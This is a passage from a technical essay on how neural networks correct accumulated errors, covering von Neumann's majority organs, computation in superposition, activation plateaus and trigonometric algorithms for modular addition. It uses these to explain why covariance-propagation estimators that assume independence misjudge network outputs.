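| 30 | 0.0006 | 0.99998 |

If a later layer subtracts the original bit from the restored one, the result is almost always 0 and its variance is about 0.000009, but an estimate that assumes the two bits are independent gives a variance of 0.5. Tracking the fourth cumulant, using the standard first correction to a Gaussian, lowers the estimated density at the threshold only from 0.78 to 0.60, while the true density is about 0.000015.

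For a bit that is rarely 1, even the estimated mean is wrong. If the bit is 1 on 1% of inputs, the noisy value has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.14. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation exceeds 0.5 only 0.026% of the time, so the estimated mean after the threshold is nearly 40 times too low.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

Engineers had to deal with accumulating errors long before anyone trained large neural networks. John von Neumann's Caltech lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, first published 1956), treated error as an essential part of computation rather than an accident. Gács (1986) explains that every component in von Neumann's model has some constant probability of failure. Gács adds that information stored anywhere in such a machine decays, so the machine must actively maintain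 it.

One of von Neumann's building blocks is the majority organ, which outputs the value that at least two of its three inputs share. Suppose a bit passes through 1,000 components in a row, and each flips it with probability 0.001 (worked calculation). The final bit is wrong 43% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Now run three copies of the chain. After every stage, three majority organs each read all three copies, and each organ supplies one copy of the next stage. If the organs also fail with probability 0.001, each copy is wrong with probability 0.002 by the time the next organs read it. At least two copies are wrong together with probability

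$$3\times0.002^2=0.000012$$

per stage, or about 1.2% over the whole chain.

The square in this formula comes from multiplying probabilities, so the design needs the components to fail independently. If one component failure in ten affects all three copies at once, the final error rises from about 1% to about 10%.

Three copies still let some errors through, and once two copies are wrong, the majority organs preserve the mistake. Von Neumann's multiplexing carries each bit on a bundle of wires, and a restoring organ pushes the bundle back towards agreement by shuffling the wires and taking majorities of three. If 90% of the wires carry a 1, this raises the share to 97.2%, and a second round raises it to 99.8% (worked calculation). The shuffling matters because the calculation also assumes that errors on the three wires in a group are independent. Networks trained on modular addition get a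 similar benefit from using several key frequencies as repeated votes.

It is reasonable here to assume that the failures are independent, but not that the values on the wires are, because nearly all of them agree, like the duplicated signals in the previous section. Von Neumann called his treatment of error unsatisfactory. Warren McCulloch, an early theorist of neural networks, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy because the scheme needed better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

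### More features than neurons

The hardware of a digital computer rarely fails, but a neural network running on it may produce errors of its own. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than a layer has neurons, which is called superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, treat each feature as a value of 0 or 1 and give it a direction in the layer's activations. The activations are then the sum of the directions of the features present. A later layer reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations, with the feature's direction as the weights.

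A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions. If there are more features than that, their directions overlap slightly, and each feature that is present adds a small error, called interference, to the reading of the others. Overlaps between random directions have random sign and a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$. With 1,000 neurons and 10 features present, the reading of an absent feature is off by about $\sqrt{10/1000}=0.1$, which is the noise level in the 30-layer example (worked calculation). With 250 features present, the error would be 0.5, too large for a threshold to correct, so superposition requires that few features are present at once.

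Storing features this way is easier than computing with them. Hänni and colleagues ask how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, so 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

Their alternative spreads each feature over many neurons. Every neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. To find the AND of features $A$ and $B$, a later layer averages all the neurons that read both. Suppose there are 20 such neurons, and $A$ is present but $B$ is not. The average should be 0, but if two of the neurons also read one other feature that is present, each of them outputs 1 and the average is 0.1. If a single neuron computed the AND, the same coincidence would make it output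 1 instead of 0.

The error in this average shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons the layer needs grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of features. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights makes all these ANDs readable. Being able to read a feature from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

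### A correcting layer between computing layers

The computed ANDs are only approximately 0 or 1, and the next layer inherits their errors. Over many layers the errors could grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues insert a correcting layer between every two computing layers. With $s$ as the largest number of features present at once, it works as follows:

1. It reads every feature, including the interference.
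2. It writes each reading, with a random sign, to a random set of about $\sqrt{n/s}$ neurons.
3. Each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number between $-2$ and 2.

The rounding function is a staircase made from ReLUs. Between 0 and 1, for example, it is $3\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac13)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac23)]$. It is flat within 1/3 of every whole number, so if the errors that reach a neuron add up to less than 1/3, the rounding removes them completely.

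Some error remains because two features that are present may write to the same neuron. Since each feature uses many neurons and shares few of them, averaging keeps this error at about $\sqrt{s/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the incoming error is small enough to round away, its size doesn't affect the remaining error, so errors don't build up from layer to layer.

A rough calculation shows how many features, $m$, such a layer can handle (worked calculation, constants left out). Each neuron receives errors from about $m/\sqrt{ns}$ features. If the errors have size $\sqrt{s/n}$ and random signs, their total is about

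$$\sqrt{\frac sn}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt{ns}}}.$$

When $s$ is fixed, this total stays below a fixed limit only if $m$ grows no faster than $n^{1.5}$. Hänni and colleagues prove the matching result that, apart from logarithmic factors, a network of width $n$ can emulate a boolean circuit of width $n^{1.5}$, using twice as many layers as the circuit has. The result covers inputs on which few values are 1 at any stage, except for a negligible fraction of them.

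This design may need very wide networks before superposition lets a layer handle more features than it has neurons. To keep the limit of 1/3 more than three standard deviations away, the total error should be about 0.1, which gives $m\approx0.01\,n^{1.5}/\sqrt s$. With $s=4$, a layer of 10,000 neurons could then handle only about 5,000 features, while a layer of a million neurons could handle about 5 million.

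Presuming independence gives a good estimate of the interference in this design, because the signs are random and the cancellation is statistical. The Gaussian assumption goes wrong at the rounding step, as it does with a threshold.

Hänni and colleagues built these networks by hand to prove what is possible. They note that real features may take more than two values and may not be sparse, and that their whole view of networks could turn out to be "thoroughly confused".

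### Whole circuits in superposition

*Circuits in Superposition* (2024) extended the idea from single logic gates to small neural networks packed into a larger one. It argued that the number of small networks that fit depends on their total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. A commenter on the post then reported that the noise in its construction grew too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* confirmed that the error calculations for several layers were wrong and replaced the construction.

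In the corrected version, $T$ small circuits, each $w$ neurons wide, share a network $n$ neurons wide, and at most $z$ circuits are active on any input. Each neuron of a small circuit has copies on several neurons of the large network. Any two neurons from different circuits share at most one large-network neuron, which limits how much one circuit can interfere with another.

The active circuits leak small errors into the inactive ones. If the next layer passed on all these errors, they would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Tw/n}$ per layer. The construction stops this with the flat half of the ReLU: a neuron that only inactive circuits use receives a negative value, and small errors are not enough to make it positive. Neurons that active circuits use have to let the signal through, so they let errors through too. The typical errors are

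$$\text{inactive circuits: }\sqrt{\frac{zw}{n}},\qquad \text{active circuits: }\sqrt{\frac{(l-1)\,z\,T\,w^2}{n^2}}\ \text{ from layer } l=2.$$

In a worked calculation that leaves out constants, a network of width 10,000 runs 2,500 circuits of width 10, with 4 active at once. Together, the circuits have 2.5 times as many neurons as the network. The error stays at about 0.06 in inactive circuits but grows in active ones from 0.1 at layer 2 to 0.55 at layer 31, just like the noise in the 30-layer example without thresholds. This construction therefore slows the growth of errors but doesn't stop it. Without the flat half of the ReLU, the errors would exceed a signal of size 1 by layer 8.

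To keep even the worst errors small, the number of circuits can be at most about $n^2/(z^2w^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. If a layer only has to store features, the number it can hold grows exponentially with its width. The formulas also assume that different circuits have uncorrelated weights. If several circuits do similar things, their errors can add up systematically instead of randomly, and assuming independence would then underestimate the total error.

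A follow-up post, *Rotations in Superposition*, tested the framework with a hand-coded network on circuits that rotate pairs of numbers. According to a comment on that post, the framework works when $T(w/n)^2$ is below 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. Under that limit, the circuits can have more neurons in total than the network only if the network is over 250 times as wide as one circuit (worked calculation).

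Training experiments also provide a little evidence. One author of *Circuits in Superposition 2* trained toy networks with a single computing layer. The circuits settled on small sets of neurons, as the construction requires, only after she added noise to the inputs to imitate errors from an earlier layer. She describes the experiment as unfinished and suspects that the training objective was wrong for encouraging superposition.

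### Plateaus in trained language models

If language models correct errors, a small change to their activations should have little effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, tested this in GPT-2 by adding the same random perturbations to activations from real text and to activations drawn from a Gaussian. The real activations sat on a plateau, where the output hardly changed until the perturbation reached a certain size. Perturbing the Gaussian activations had more effect.

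An estimator that treats activations as Gaussian describes something closer to the random activations than to the real ones, so it would probably overstate how much an early error changes the output. The size of that overstatement is unknown because Heimersheim and Mendel did not test an estimator.

They also found that pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output more than pushing it in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because differences between the baselines might explain much of it. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus "weak evidence" of error correction.

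Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, gradually changed GPT-2 Large's activations from those for one text to those for another. In some cases the output barely changed at first, then switched abruptly to what the model would produce for the second text, and then barely changed again. A value with two levels behaves this way when it passes through a threshold. Freezing the attention outputs left these plateaus in place, but freezing the MLP outputs removed them. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation, so the rescaling that accounts for some self-repair can't be the only cause.

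Training appears to create these regions. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studied models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the related *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) followed OLMo-7B through training. Models with random weights had no stable regions. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models, and different regions seemed to correspond to different meanings. Moving between two prompts usually crossed only one boundary, although the gates of hundreds or thousands of neurons changed sign along the way. A stable region is therefore not simply the flat part of one neuron's activation function.

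To correct interference, a model must stay sensitive to its own features, so a plateau in every direction would show only that the model is robust. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested for this sensitivity in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They perturbed the residual stream at layer 2 and measured the effect near the end of the network. They obtained one kind of candidate feature by contrasting prompts. For gender, they averaged the difference in activations between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

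For each pair of candidate directions, they measured how far they had to push the activation along each one, and along mixtures of the two, before the response crossed a set level. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two components of a push that just reaches this level, each divided by the push needed in that direction alone. The measurements closely fit the curve

$$x_1^p+x_2^p=1.$$

If $p=2$, only the overall size of the push matters, but if $p$ is larger, a push along a mixture of the two directions has to go further than a push along either one alone. An even mixture has to go further by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$, which gives the last column of this table for Gemma-2-9B (worked calculation).

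| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | under 1% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
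| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

(A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to split activations into a large set of candidate features.) The result for contrasting prompts held in all six models. It also held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layers, the source of the text or the way they measured the response. The effect is small, though. A threshold that responded to each feature separately would require 41% extra push.

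The candidate directions may not match the model's real features exactly, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this in a two-layer toy network with known features, where $p$ was between 3 and 3.4. When they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, $p$ fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to the values in language models. The toy network has binary features and an unusual activation function, so they put little weight on the exact values of $p$ it gives.

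An exponent $p$ above 2 matters for superposition because a response with $p=2$ can favour at most as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions. But a high $p$ is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

Plateaus also don't prove that models correct errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that they may reflect a general robustness that models learn in training. Or real activations may lie near a curved surface, and later layers may push small deviations back onto it without treating any fixed direction as a feature. Covariance propagation would still have difficulty in that case, because a mean and a covariance matrix can't describe a curved surface, just as they can't describe a bit.

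## Modular addition by exact trigonometric identities

A circle is another shape that a mean and a covariance matrix describe badly. A point equally likely to be anywhere on the unit circle has mean 0 and variance 1/2 in each coordinate, and the coordinates have covariance 0. Covariance propagation therefore treats the point as a round Gaussian cloud that is densest in the middle, where the point never is. Some small networks do arithmetic on such circles. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how one of them does it.

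Their network is a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, which means it adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, $100+50$ gives 37. The network reads $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and produces a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised the training examples after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but took around 10,000 passes to get nearly all the unseen pairs right. This long delay between memorising and generalising is called grokking.

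### From numbers to angles and back

The trained network adds numbers roughly the way one adds hours on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 hours plus 7 hours is $240+210=450$ degrees. This is one full turn plus 90 degrees, and a full turn changes nothing, so the result is 3 o'clock without having to subtract 12.

The network uses several such clocks that run at different speeds. A clock with frequency $k$ moves $k/113$ of a turn for each unit, so the angle for the number $a$ is $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The calculation has four steps:

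1. The embedding, a table with one vector for each number, turns $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_ka)$, $\sin(w_ka)$, $\cos(w_kb)$ and $\sin(w_kb)$ at a few key frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values using the angle-addition identities:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights apply a further identity to get the cosine of $w_k(a+b-c)$. With $\theta_k$ as short for $w_k(a+b)$, it is

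$$\cos(\theta_k-w_kc)=\cos\theta_k\cos(w_kc)+\sin\theta_k\sin(w_kc).$$

4. The network adds these cosines over the key frequencies to get the logit for $c$.

The third step is only a weighted sum, because $\cos(w_kc)$ and $\sin(w_kc)$ are constants that the network can store as weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens at every frequency when $c$ is the right answer, so the right answer gets the largest logit.

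The second step is harder, because the network has to multiply a value that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, since a head multiplies the values it reads by its attention weights, and both can depend on the input numbers. Two of the four heads compute products of this kind, each at a single frequency. The other two seem to amplify the sines and cosines from the embedding. The MLP computes the remaining products with many ReLU neurons, none of which computes a product exactly.

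### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

Nanda and colleagues first split the embedding into waves over the numbers 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial weight. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of them, which are its key frequencies: $k=14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The output weights, which map the MLP's 512 neurons to 113 logits, use the same five key frequencies. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce these weights with an error of less than 0.55% of their size. Along each direction, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the MLP's activations. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance across all 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

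A formula can fit a network's activations well even if the network doesn't rely on it, so Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over inputs. Assigning equal probability to each of 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
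|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with single-frequency formulas | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Remove all but the key frequencies from the logits | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Replace the logits with the best-fitting sum of five cosines | $4.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's activations | 5.27 |

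Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than guessing, while keeping only those directions made it perform better than the full network. The parts that the formula leaves out therefore seem to be mostly noise, not a second method. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

Four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus, and every network that learned to generalise used some version of this algorithm. The fit was not always as close. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two key frequencies, and the sum of cosines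 explained just 64% of the variance in its logits, even though its answers were almost always right. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained with different learning rules to add modulo 31 also rely on a small set of input frequencies.

### The correct logit is constant

Let $y$ be the right answer, and suppose that all five key frequencies have a weight of 1 (worked calculation). The logit of the right answer is

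$$\sum_{k}\big[\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_ky)+\sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_ky)\big].$$

Since $y$ either equals $a+b$ or differs from it by 113, the two have the same angle at every frequency. Each bracket is then $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$, and the logit is exactly 5 on all 12,769 inputs. Each of the ten products in the sum varies between 0 and 1, but whenever a squared cosine falls, the squared sine at the same frequency rises by the same amount.

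Now suppose that an estimator has no information that connects the network's representation of $a+b$ with the label $y$, and presumes that they are independent. Every sine and cosine has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/2, so each product has an estimated mean of 0 and an estimated variance of 1/4. For ten products this gives

$$\text{mean}=0,\qquad\text{variance}=10\times\tfrac14=2.5,\qquad\text{standard deviation}\approx1.58.$$

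The true mean is 5 and the true standard deviation is 0. An estimate that assumes independence gets both wrong here, whereas it gets the mean right and only the variance wrong when one component adds $c$ and a later one subtracts it.

The estimate does describe the logit of a random candidate answer $c$, which has a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1.58. But the estimator cannot distinguish the right answer from any other, so it must also predict that the network is right only 1 time in 113.

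In the trained network, the correct logit is only approximately constant. The sum of cosines leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained. If this remainder is spread evenly over right and wrong answers, the correct logit varies with a standard deviation of about 0.36 on the same scale (worked calculation). This is small compared with 1.58, and even smaller compared with the gap between 0 and 5.

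### What covariances can and cannot show

The label has zero covariance with each input, so tracking these covariances would not help. If $a$ is 40, for example, and $b$ runs from 0 to 112, the label takes each of its 113 values exactly once. The same happens for any other value of $a$. So if $b$ is random, $y$ is independent of $a$, and by the same argument $y$ is independent of $b$ if $a$ is random. Every function of $a$ alone then has zero covariance with every function of $y$ alone, so tracking more pairwise statistics doesn't help either. The three numbers are pairwise independent, like the two independent coin flips and their product in the first section.

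The relation first appears in the third cumulants. Take $\cos(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\cos(wy)$ at one key frequency (worked calculation). Their means are 0 and every pair is uncorrelated, so the third cumulant is simply the average of their product. Expanding $\cos(wy)=\cos(w(a+b))$ gives

$$\kappa\big(\cos wa,\cos wb,\cos wy\big)=\mathbb{E}[\cos^2wa]\,\mathbb{E}[\cos^2wb]-\mathbb{E}[\cos wa\sin wa]\,\mathbb{E}[\cos wb\sin wb]=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12-0=\tfrac14.$$

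Three other combinations at the same frequency are nonzero:

$$\kappa\big(\sin wa,\sin wb,\cos wy\big)=-\tfrac14,$$

$$\kappa\big(\sin wa,\cos wb,\sin wy\big)=\kappa\big(\cos wa,\sin wb,\sin wy\big)=\tfrac14.$$

The correct logit contains the second combination with a minus sign and the other three with a plus sign. Each of the four therefore adds 1/4 to the logit's mean, which makes 1 per frequency and 5 in total. With five frequencies, $a$, $b$ and $y$ each have ten sines and cosines, so there are 1,000 ways to choose one from each. Only 20 of these triples have a nonzero third cumulant. An estimator that tracks those 20 gets the mean exactly right, but it needs a way to identify them.

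Covariance propagation gets the variance of the logit wrong even if it is given the fact that $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ always equals $\cos(w_ky)$, and likewise for the sines (worked calculation). It now gives the correct mean of 5, but its product rule for Gaussian values gives each squared sine or cosine a variance of 1/2 instead of 1/8. It also sets the covariance between the squared sine and the squared cosine to zero, as it did for the products in the identity $(a+b)^2-a^2-b^2-2ab=0$. The estimated variance of the logit is therefore $10\times\tfrac12=5$. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.24, which is further from the correct value of 0 than the 1.58 it gave without this information.

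Fourth cumulants correct the error. A sine or cosine has a fourth cumulant of $-3/8$ with itself, and the combination that contains the sine twice and the cosine twice has one of $-1/8$. At each frequency the variance becomes

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac38-\tfrac38-2\times\tfrac18=0.$$

### How far the right answer stands out

With only one frequency, the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 changes the angle by $14\times8=112$ steps of $1/113$ of a turn. That is almost a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. According to Nanda and colleagues, this is why the network adds several frequencies, since a wrong answer that scores well at one usually scores badly at another. The table gives the cosines for several wrong answers, with equal weights (worked calculation; the totals use unrounded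 values).

| Distance from the right answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 12 | −1.00 | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.97 | −0.99 | −3.77 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |
| 22 | −0.15 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2.39 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, the two that are 16 away from the correct answer score highest, at 2.59. The correct answer therefore scores at least 2.41 higher than any other, and this margin is the same for every input because the logits depend only on the distance. The real network gives frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times the weight of the others. With those relative weights, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 22 away instead of 16, and their logits are 49% of the correct one instead of 52%.

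The margin determines how large the weights need to be. If the network multiplied every cosine by 7, the correct logit would be 35 and the loss would be about $1.4\times10^{-7}$, close to the loss Nanda and colleagues measured (worked calculation). An estimator could use the fact that the largest logit is always 35 and still treat the label as unrelated to which logit is largest. It would then assign the label's logit an average of 0 and predict a loss of about 35. This is far worse than the 4.73 for guessing, because the estimator's assumptions imply that the network is extremely confident and nearly always wrong.

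A network that gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies would separate the right answer from the others perfectly. For a prime modulus $p$ and a wrong answer at distance $x$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kx}{p}\right)=-\frac12.$$

To see why, let $k$ run from 0 to $p-1$ instead. The $p$ angles are then evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines add up to 0. The term for $k=0$ is 1, so the others add up to $-1$. The terms for $k$ and $p-k$ are equal, and the sum above contains one from each such pair.

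For $p=113$, the correct logit is then 56 and every wrong one is exactly $-1/2$, so the inputs determine only which of the 113 logits is the correct one (worked calculation). An estimate that presumes independence gives the correct logit a mean of 0 and a variance of 28, or a standard deviation of about 5.3, so the true value is more than ten standard deviations from the estimated mean. This error grows as the identity fixes the output more completely; with five frequencies, it is only about three standard deviations.

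*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that a network with one hidden layer, trained to add four numbers modulo 47, learned all the frequencies.

### The same algorithm for multiplication

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that when small transformers learn modular multiplication, their embeddings seem to need every frequency only because earlier researchers put the numbers in the wrong order. That apparent need had made the sparse circuit for addition look like a special case. For a prime modulus, every nonzero number is a power of one suitable number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5 (worked calculation).

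Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, wrote the numbers as powers of a fixed base, and sorted them by exponent before looking for periodic patterns. In this order, only four frequencies carried substantial weight, and 96.9% of the MLP's neurons each responded to a single frequency. The network turns multiplication into addition of exponents and uses the same kind of trigonometric algorithm as networks trained on modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the algorithm to the operations of other mathematical groups.

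The order matters for an estimator that tracks a short list of cumulants, because a few sines and cosines describe the network in the right order, while the ordinary order spreads the same relation over all 56 frequencies. Whoever builds the estimator has to know which quantities to use before choosing among their cumulants.

### Addition in language models

Some language models, though not trained specifically for modular addition, seem to have learned related methods for ordinary addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 encodes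 the last digit, and the circle with period 2 encodes whether the number is even.

To test whether the models use this shape, the researchers ran a prompt with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's vector for that number with the helix's vector for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with up to 8.34 for the model's own vector for the right number. The helix, which has only nine components, did better than the nine directions in which the vectors vary most (6.13) and a polynomial of the same size (3.09).

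Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds much as the small network does. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of $a$ and $b$ to the last position in the prompt. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of $a+b$, and later MLPs use that helix to raise the logit of the answer.

The covariance problem also arises on the circles (worked calculation). The numbers from 0 to 99 are spread evenly around each of the four circles, because 100 is a multiple of all four periods. The position of $a+b$ on any circle is therefore independent of $a$ alone and of $b$ alone. But on the straight part of the helix, a larger $a$ tends to give a larger sum. Covariances would therefore carry some information about the size of the answer but none about its last digit.

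The helix also helps explain the models' mistakes. GPT-J gets 80.5% of the sums right. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. In a worked calculation that gives the four periods equal weight, the right answer scores 4 and an answer that is wrong by 1 scores only 1.12. An answer that is wrong by 10 scores 3.81, because it has made whole turns on three of the four circles. The right answer leads it by only 0.19 out of 4, compared with a margin of 2.41 out of 5 in the network that adds modulo 113, so a small error can change the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these mistakes to the same period of 10 in the model's logits. They attribute the excess of low answers to a general bias toward smaller numbers.

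The evidence is weaker for the central step, where Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities. They could not isolate this calculation, so it is unclear how close GPT-J comes to an exact cancellation between sines and cosines. The helix of $a+b$ also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm. They mention a competing view that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than by using a single algorithm.

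In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group together write a vector whose angle gives $a+b$ modulo the group's period.

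Each of these neurons multiplies two numbers, which is a natural way to get the products in the angle-addition identities. For questions about hours, weekdays or months, each factor responds to a different input in about 17 of the 28 neurons, but in ordinary sums both factors respond to both inputs. Feucht and colleagues therefore come closer to the missing step than earlier work did, but they do not show that the neurons follow the identities exactly.

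Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same base-10 circles as for ordinary sums, and only later converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle with a period of 12, which it could turn to get the answer directly. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114. Numbers that differ by 100 have the same position on every one of the base-10 circles, so the circles alone cannot distinguish 14 from 114. These findings come from one model, and they did not study how it converts the sum to a month.

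A circle in a model's activations is thus weak evidence about how the model computes. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. The LSTM's number vectors had the stronger peak at period 10, but a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from them no better than chance, while it could do so fairly reliably from the transformer's vectors. Fu and colleagues list the work of Nanda and colleagues among the studies that inferred too much from such peaks. This criticism applies to Nanda and colleagues' evidence from peaks, but not to their ablations.

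Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, re-examined the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied, to test whether a shape belongs to the quantity researchers were looking for or to a related one. In $23\times17=391$, for example, the last digit depends only on $3\times7=21$, so a circle for the last digit could come from the model's representation of 21. Kumar and colleagues removed such related quantities from the activations and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger. In 81% of 1,330 cases it did not, and they count these shapes as inherited from a related quantity. Only 46 cases passed this test and three others, which checked whether the quantity is readable, whether it has a definite shape and whether changing the shape changes the output.

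They consider 46 a conservative count, because a case must pass a strict threshold on every test, and the result depends on which related quantities they listed. Inherited shapes also affected the output about as often as the others, so the models may well use them. But an estimator that assigned such a circle to the wrong quantity would track the wrong cumulants and could miss the identity that determines the output.

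## Modular addition by approximate cancellation across many neurons

Many networks that learn modular addition cannot directly multiply a value that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, because they only take weighted sums and apply a fixed function to each result. If that function squares its input, the network can get the product from the square of a sum, since $(x+y)^2=x^2+y^2+2xy$. Squaring also produces terms unrelated to the answer, so the network needs many neurons whose unwanted terms cancel. This cancellation is usually approximate, unlike the exact identities in the previous section.

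### One neuron's product of cosines

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve modular addition in a network with one hidden layer and squared activations. Each neuron has one frequency $k$ and three phases, which are fixed shifts of the angle. With

$$\alpha=w_ka+\varphi_1,\qquad \beta=w_kb+\varphi_2,\qquad \gamma=w_kc+\varphi_3,$$

the neuron adds $\cos\alpha$ and $\cos\beta$, squares the sum, and contributes $(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta)^2\cos\gamma$ to the logit of candidate answer $c$. The square expands to

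$$1+\tfrac12\cos2\alpha+\tfrac12\cos2\beta+\cos(\alpha+\beta)+\cos(\alpha-\beta).$$

Multiplying this by $\cos\gamma$ gives nine cosines. Only the one with the angle $\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ depends on $a+b-c$ alone, and its phase is $\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$. Gromov chooses the phases so that $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$, which removes the phase from this term and leaves one in each of the others:

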